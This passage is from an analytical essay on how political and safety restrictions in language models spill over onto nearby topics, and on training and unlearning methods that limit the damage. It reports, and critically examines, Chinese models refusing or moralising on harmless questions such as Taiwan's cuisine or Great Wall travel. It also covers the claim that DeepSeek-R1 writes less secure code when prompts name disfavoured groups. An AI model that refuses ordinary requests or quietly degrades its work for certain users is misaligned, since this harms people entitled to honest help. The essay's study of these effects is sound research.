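China's rules mainly cover what models say about China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from a Slovak institute that studies Asia, tested whether the rules also affect answers about other places. The author asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions, ranging from cuisine to human rights, about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The author then used Claude to score how far each answer had drifted from the place in question towards official Chinese rhetoric.

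All four models answered normally about the 36 countries on cuisine, geography, education and most economic topics. On political topics, some of them changed the subject. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia and then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. Questions about elections, corruption and press freedom abroad also led to similar changes of subject, whether or not the country was friendly to China.

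The table shows how often official Chinese content displaced a substantial part of the answer. The first column covers one question about each country's policy on Taiwan.

| Model | Policy on Taiwan, in English | Ten most sensitive topics, in English | Ten most sensitive topics, in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 86% | 14% | 14% |
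| GLM-5 | 42% | 8% | 62% |

Questions about human rights in Estonia and in China share nearly all their words, though the underlying facts have little in common. Kimi and DeepSeek seem to have learned to react to the subject rather than the country. This is the same kind of hidden entanglement as in *TOFU*, and the result is close to a collateral refusal, because the models presumably still contain the facts about Estonia.

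Qwen was the exception: it was the strictest of the four models about Taiwan policy but rarely drifted on the other sensitive topics. If Taiwan policy is one of the ten topics, as its high rate suggests, Qwen averaged only about 6% on the other nine in English. A firm rule about one subject can therefore stay narrow even when related questions use similar language, although that overlap seems to make spillover likely.

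These figures are rough because the author asked each question once per language. The author also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions. The results therefore describe what an OpenRouter user would see, which may differ from how the underlying models behave.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

One surprising claim is that political restrictions made a model worse at programming. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, November 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in reporting dangers in AI-written code.

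Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the opening instruction. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a customer, a place or both, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran every combination five times on the raw model, which produced 30,250 answers, or 250 per version. Another language model rated how vulnerable the code was on a scale from 1 to 5. It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person had also rated.

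R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rise is 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

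Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives an exact rate for only this one specific scenario. Some caution is justified. With 250 answers in each group, 19% is about 48 vulnerable programs and 27.2% is 68. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But with 120 versions to compare with the plain one, chance alone could produce three or four such gaps, in either direction. CrowdStrike mentions no correction for this. Combining all the versions that mention Tibet would be a far stronger test, and CrowdStrike has the data to do it.

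The comparison also changes both the type of system and its location. Code for an industrial control system might be more vulnerable regardless of location, perhaps because the model attempts something more complicated. CrowdStrike also tested requests for control systems with no location given, but didn't report the rate of vulnerable code in its post.

The baseline is uncertain. The tests first made news in September 2025, when the OECD's database of AI incidents recorded them as *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). At that time, The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gave a figure of about 23% for ordinary requests. The two rounds may have used different tasks or definitions, but if the baseline were 23%, the Tibet result would be well within the range of chance.

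Those early reports also point to a different explanation, that R1 may write worse code for any customer it has learned to treat as objectionable, including politically sensitive groups. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code for a system run by the Islamic State contained nearly twice as many flaws as normal. Developers outside China also train models not to help terrorists, so this result may have nothing to do with Chinese politics.

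CrowdStrike suggests a similar explanation, emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour much more widely. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. Training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate "Uyghurs" or "Falun Gong" with something bad, and that association may have affected its code. If so, these political topics and coding are entangled even though they share no facts. But CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

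One notable attempted replication found no effect. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, LessWrong user gersonkroiz and a collaborator in a research training programme tested two of the political triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. gersonkroiz saw no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control, either on the 1-to-5 scale or on yes-or-no questions about particular flaws.

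This is weak evidence against the original result. With 100 answers per condition, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. The replication also found vulnerable code in 85% of answers to prompts without any trigger, which left little room for an increase. One commenter read the code and agreed that most of it was insecure, so the tasks or the standard for judging the code must have differed greatly from CrowdStrike's. The replicators say their approach may be at fault.

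CrowdStrike's figures on refusals are easier to believe. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, and then replied that it couldn't assist. So it had the skill and knowledge for the task, and the loss was a collateral refusal.

Even if the increase in insecure code is real, it was confined to prompts with the trigger words. On prompts without them, R1's rate of insecure code was 19%, close to the 16% that Uren quotes for a Western open model. The increase would not have shown up in the work of a developer who never mentions Tibet, or on an ordinary coding benchmark.

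### Rules attached to a name

Some very narrow restrictions still affect ordinary requests. In the CEIAS test, Qwen handled cuisine, geography and education normally for all 36 countries but failed 39 of the 40 questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek failed 36 of the Taiwan questions, Kimi 35 and GLM 20. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first said that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, then described the food as part of Chinese cuisine.

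Entanglement is a poor explanation for this. A recipe for beef noodle soup doesn't require any knowledge about sovereignty, and the same models could discuss food in other contexts without trouble. The more likely cause is a rule triggered by the name "Taiwan" in any context. A rule also based on what the user was asking could be just as strict about sovereignty without restricting recipes.

Pan and Xu came across another case by accident. They asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall near Beijing, and it refused. They suggest that the cause may be a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong. If they are right, a restriction on discussing a political leader also blocked a travel question.

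Chinese regulation encourages this kind of rule. According to CEIAS, developers must maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which probably includes the names of political leaders. A filter on a person's name also blocks requests about everyone else with that name. If 50 people share a name and users ask about each of them equally often, the filter blocks 49 harmless requests for every one it was meant to stop. That ratio depends on how common the name is, so it would be the same if the restricted person were as obscure as Carmen Montenegro.

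The regulations do limit unnecessary refusals. Before release, a model has to respond acceptably to at least 90% of the sensitive questions in a test set, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. But CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves. A company could fill that part of the test with questions about cooking and arithmetic, and its model would pass even if it refused most harmless questions about Taiwan.

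What counts as harmless also depends on who is judging. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared how often major models refused to write critical flyers and poems about different jurisdictions. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, it warns that applications built on these models could spread restrictions that reflect particular governments' efforts to stifle criticism. A government that bans such criticism would want a model to refuse these requests, but the same refusal is collateral for a user in a country that protects it.

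## Can a better method remove the extra cost of an entangled topic?

If a crude restriction can do a lot of damage even when its topic is isolated, a careful one might do little damage even when its topic is entangled. Much of the extra loss would then come from the method rather than the topic. Several recent methods try to preserve whatever is close to the restricted material. They can only help with overlap inside the model, not with knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses.

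### Training steps that avoid general skills

Young's tax rate describes how much restriction an ideal method could achieve without reducing the model's capability. Two safety training methods are designed to approach this limit. Each calculates an ordinary training step, then subtracts the part that would affect general skills.

Suppose a model has only two weights. A step of safety training would change them by (2, 1), and the loss on maths problems rises fastest in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The overlap is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part of the step that raises the maths loss is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this part leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new step has no overlap with the maths direction, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so if it is small enough, the model stays about as good at maths as before.

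But the new step has a length of 1, while the original had a length of about 2.24. Even if the developer stretches the new step to the original length, it achieves only 45% of the original safety gain. Young's formula gives the same answer, because the tax rate in this example is 0.8 and √(1 − 0.8) is about 0.45.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* introduced a method of this kind called orthogonal gradient projection, or OGPSA. It computes gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, turns them into perpendicular directions $u_j$ of length 1, and replaces each safety gradient $g$ with

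$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j \rangle\, u_j.$$

The formula ignores the sign of the overlap, so it also removes any part of the step that would have improved the protected skills.

The table shows how many percentage points test scores changed from those of the original models, and the final score for resisting harmful requests. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary safety training, and the second is for the same training with projection.

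| Model and training | MMLU, 57 subjects | IFEval, exact instructions | AdvGLUE, altered text | StrongREJECT, resisting harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | −1.1 → −0.1 | −10.2 → −7.0 | −4.4 → −2.7 | 97.3% → 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairs | −4.9 → +0.5 | −26.1 → −3.5 | −13.1 → +3.3 | 97.7% → 85.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation | −1.5 → −0.3 | −7.0 → −1.3 | −8.1 → −7.8 | 90.5% → 87.4% |
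| Qwen 2.5 7B, pairs | −0.1 → −0.7 | −1.1 → −0.9 | −3.0 → −3.5 | 63.6% → 72.6% |

Projection helped most when Llama was trained on pairs of answers, but it also weakened the restriction in that case, which could explain part of the recovery. Projection barely improved Qwen's handling of altered text.

The results depended on which examples the researchers protected. When they trained Qwen on pairs and protected only helpfulness, it scored 1.9% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, compared with 1.6% without projection. When they protected only truthfulness, it scored 3.2%, close to the original 3.3%, but followed instructions slightly less well. The protected directions also went out of date. Qwen scored 3.4% on SimpleQA when the researchers recalculated the directions every five steps and 1.5% when they never did, which fits the drift that Springer and colleagues predicted.

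Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect representations instead of gradients. Their method, NSPO, has three steps:

1. Run 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code through the original model, and record the representations that enter each weight matrix $W$. Together these form a matrix $K$.
2. Find the directions that these representations hardly use.
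3. During safety training, change $W$ only along those directions.

A change $\Delta$ confined to the unused directions satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, so $(W + \Delta)K = WK$, and the matrix produces the same outputs for the 1,000 examples as before. In principle this holds however long training lasts, whereas OGPSA's protection weakens as the weights change. In practice almost no direction is completely unused, so the researchers set a cutoff for what counts as unused.

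NSPO caused very small losses. Qwen 2.5 7B lost at most 0.04 points on any of seven general tests. Llama 3 8B lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, which judges answers to everyday instructions, and at most 0.7 on the others. An existing method called W-DOOR restricted Qwen about as strongly. Under either method, Qwen gave harmful answers to 0.5% of requests in the HarmBench test. But W-DOOR cut Qwen's school maths score from 81.7% to 57.9%, while NSPO left it at 82.0%. The models learned to refuse the same kinds of request, so the topic can't explain the difference.

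However, these skills are far from the refused topics, and the protected maths examples came from the same source as the school maths test. Neither study reports separate scores for subjects such as virology. Niu and colleagues also found that protecting more examples, up to 2,000, preserved more capability but made the models less safe, because each added example leaves fewer unused directions. A topic that overlaps with many valuable skills would presumably leave even fewer.

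### Removing what facts have in common

A developer who wants to remove dangerous facts could also avoid damaging general knowledge by working out which parts of the update are specific to those facts. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) calculated the update that would make a small Llama model forget that the capital of France is Paris. It was 84% similar to the update for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid, and about 10% similar to the update for a fact about salt. One of the many ways to make "Paris" a less likely answer is to damage the model's knowledge of what a capital is.

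An update to a weight matrix is the product of the representation that enters it and the gradient that comes back from the output. Both contain parts that many facts share. CIR removes these parts before it multiplies the two:

1. Run the texts to be forgotten through the model, and record the representations and gradients at the layers that seem to store most factual knowledge.
2. Find what these have in common, which means their average and the main directions in which they vary. Sondej and Yang used 24 directions for the representations and 36 for the gradients.
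3. Subtract the common parts, and update the weights with what remains.
4. Recalculate the common parts after each pass through the texts.

The researchers tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with the facts behind 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They stopped unlearning once the model's prediction loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Gradient difference and circuit breaking lowered accuracy by at most one point within that limit, so they raised the limit to 3% for those two methods. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training each model on other facts from the same field.

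After this retraining, biology accuracy had fallen 80 times as much with CIR as with the better of the two ordinary methods. The ratio overstates CIR's advantage because the ordinary method's fall was so small. It can't have been more than 1.25 points, since accuracy can't fall by more than 100. CIR still removed far more knowledge that stayed removed, and did much less general damage.

A related result suggests that much of the usual damage does not produce lasting forgetting. In 50 unlearning runs, retraining could undo only the forgetting that happened after the loss on the retained text had risen by 0.1%. If this holds more widely, accepting heavy damage to adjacent knowledge for the sake of more thorough forgetting is not worthwhile.

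Sondej and Yang don't report scores for subjects close to the target, and a limit on average loss gives those subjects little protection. If virology made up a thousandth of the Wikipedia text, the loss on virology could double without breaking the 0.1% limit. But they also trained the model to keep its representations of ordinary biology text steady, which probably helped protect those subjects. CIR still worked without that training, but it removed less.

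The test may also have been fairly easy, because the forget set consisted of three short sentences per fact, written to contain as little harmless material as possible. CIR treats whatever is common as irrelevant, which makes sense for separate facts but less sense for a skill like Mythos 5's ability to predict how a virus's shell assembles. That skill seems to come from general biological reasoning, so the common part may be what makes the model dangerous.

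### Protecting the neighbours directly

The most direct approach is to find the retained examples closest to the target and give them special treatment. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort the CIFAR-100 photographs into 20 broad groups. They then tried to make it stop recognising aquarium fish as fish while still recognising the four other kinds of fish.

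The method has two stages. The first raises the loss on aquarium fish and holds the loss on the 95 unrelated classes steady, but does nothing to preserve performance on the other fish. After this stage, the network recognised only 0.1% of the training pictures of other fish. The second stage trains the network on the other fish again, but removes from each training step any part that would change the average loss on aquarium fish or on the unrelated classes.

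Holding an average steady turned out not to be enough. Suppose that two forgotten pictures each have a loss of 5. If one falls to 0 and the other rises to 10, the average is unchanged, but the network now recognises the first picture. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the losses before and after and penalise the distance between the two lists,

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - b_i)^2},$$

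which is 5 in this example.

On new photographs, the original network recognised 90% of aquarium fish and 80% of other fish. The full method reduced these figures to 2% and 78%. Without the penalty, they were 14% and 87%, so the network recognised other fish better but also recognised more aquarium fish. The full method also restricts more strictly than leaving the pictures out of training. A network retrained without any aquarium fish still classed 38% of the removed pictures as fish, presumably because they look like other fish.

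Another of their experiments measured errors that resemble collateral refusals. They trained a language model to detect hateful text, but labelled all the hateful sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then used unlearning to correct the mistake. Their careful method reduced the share of these sentences that the model wrongly passed from 78% to 14%. But it also raised the share of harmless sentences about the same people that the model wrongly flagged from 5% to 14%, while accuracy on all other sentences hardly changed. SalUn corrected the mistake about as well, but left the model wrongly flagging 42% of the harmless sentences. The careful method therefore avoided most of the wrongful flags that SalUn added, but still nearly tripled the original rate.

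Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, protected neighbours while removing facts about famous people from Llama 3 8B. Their adaptive neighbourhood sampling ranks the retained examples by how close their representations are to the forget set, and trains on the closest ones more often. An example's weight in the sampling is

$$w = 1 + \beta \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{n}\right),$$

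where $n$ is the number of examples that get extra weight. With $\beta = 2$ and $n = 100$, for instance, the closest example comes up almost three times as often as a distant one, and the fiftieth twice as often.

On the RWKU benchmark, the original model scored 87.6 on neighbouring facts. Without this sampling, the method lowered that score to 61.6 or 65.3, depending on the training algorithm. Adding the sampling raised it to 67.7 or 71.1 and barely changed the average score on the target facts. The sampling therefore prevented about a quarter of the drop on neighbouring facts. The MMLU average stayed within 0.3 points of the original, so it would not have revealed the remaining drop of 16 to 20 points.

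*Forgetting Has Neighbors* proposes changing the labels the network learns for the forgotten examples. Half of the couch pictures stay in the training data, so a network properly retrained without the other half still recognises 47% of the deleted couches. Giving the deleted couches random labels conflicts with this behaviour. Local teacher distillation instead trains a small network on only the retained pictures most similar to the deleted ones, then uses its predictions as the new labels.

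With this method, accuracy on couches differed from the retrained network's by an average of 4.9 points across retained, deleted and new pictures, compared with 12.4 points for the next best method. Accuracy on new couches was still 6.6 points below the retrained network's. Choosing similar pictures was essential, because a small network trained on random pictures recognised almost none of the deleted couches. When that network's predictions were used as labels, accuracy on new couches was 12 points below the retrained network's. The method took about four minutes, compared with 26 for retraining.

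### Neighbours that nobody listed

A developer doesn't have to name the neighbours by hand. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used the network's own representations to choose which pictures counted as neighbours. They also misfiled a fifth of the other fish as unrelated. Accuracy on other fish fell by less than a point on new photographs, although accuracy on aquarium fish rose from 2% to 5%. But the misfiled pictures were still in the retain set, and the remaining four fifths were still treated as neighbours. Nobody in these studies left out a whole neighbouring subject to see what happened to it.

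The method that Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* needs even less information about the neighbours. It uses only the average representation of the retained data, and applies stronger unlearning to the examples closest to that average. They report better results than methods that train on the retained data itself. Their tests include the invented authors from *TOFU*, where all the retained data is fairly similar. If the retained data covered cookery and football as well as immunology, the average would contain little information about immunology.

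So developers don't have to name the neighbouring topics, but most of these methods still need examples of them. Good examples are hard to choose for hazardous biology, because text too close to the target topic can undo the forgetting, as it did with RMU.

The results of Xu and colleagues may show the same problem. With neighbourhood sampling, their models revealed less of the target in answer to direct questions, but more in answer to prompts designed to extract it. The score on those prompts rose from 26.8 to 32.5 with one training algorithm and from 31.5 to 34.0 with the other. These rises are small enough that they could be noise. If they are real, protecting the neighbours left part of the target where an attacker could still extract it, and the average score did not show this.

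### Differences between methods and between topics

Cheng and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison between the effect of the method and the effect of the topic. As well as testing the removal of aquarium fish, they removed dogs from a network trained to recognise mammals. Four methods each cut accuracy on new photographs of both targets to below 10%. The table shows the drop in accuracy on the neighbours, in percentage points.

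| Method | Other fish, after removing aquarium fish | Other mammals, after removing dogs |
|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 77 | 58 |
| SalUn | 45 | 39 |
| SCRUB | 25 | 13 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2 | 4 |

Changing the method changed the loss by up to 75 points for fish and 54 for dogs, compared with between 2 and 20 points for changing the topic. The method also mattered more than the concept in the image generators, despite the erasure bound. Su and colleagues found large differences between unlearning algorithms on the same hundred forget sets, though their gentler algorithms may have removed very little.

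Even the differences between the columns may not come from the topics, because the two experiments used different kinds of network. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the fish experiment with the kind of network they had used for dogs, SCRUB lowered the score on the other fish by only 2 points instead of 25. The target, neighbours and method were the same. Some of the loss that seems to come from an entangled topic may therefore depend on how a particular model represents that topic.

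The range between methods also depends on how bad the worst one is, and a developer would not choose that one. It is fairer to compare topics under a good method, and they still differed. With the paper's own method, accuracy on the neighbours fell by 2 points for fish, 4 for dogs, 10 for sentences about LGBTQ people and 15 for photographs of women's faces. In the faces experiment, the neighbours differed from the target only in looking young or wearing glasses. Forgetting also became less complete in that order, leaving accuracy on the target at 2%, 3%, 14% and 25%, so the gap between fish and faces would probably have been wider at equal forgetting. The four experiments used different data and models, and nobody measured entanglement in any of them, but the largest loss occurred where the target and its neighbours were hardest to tell apart.
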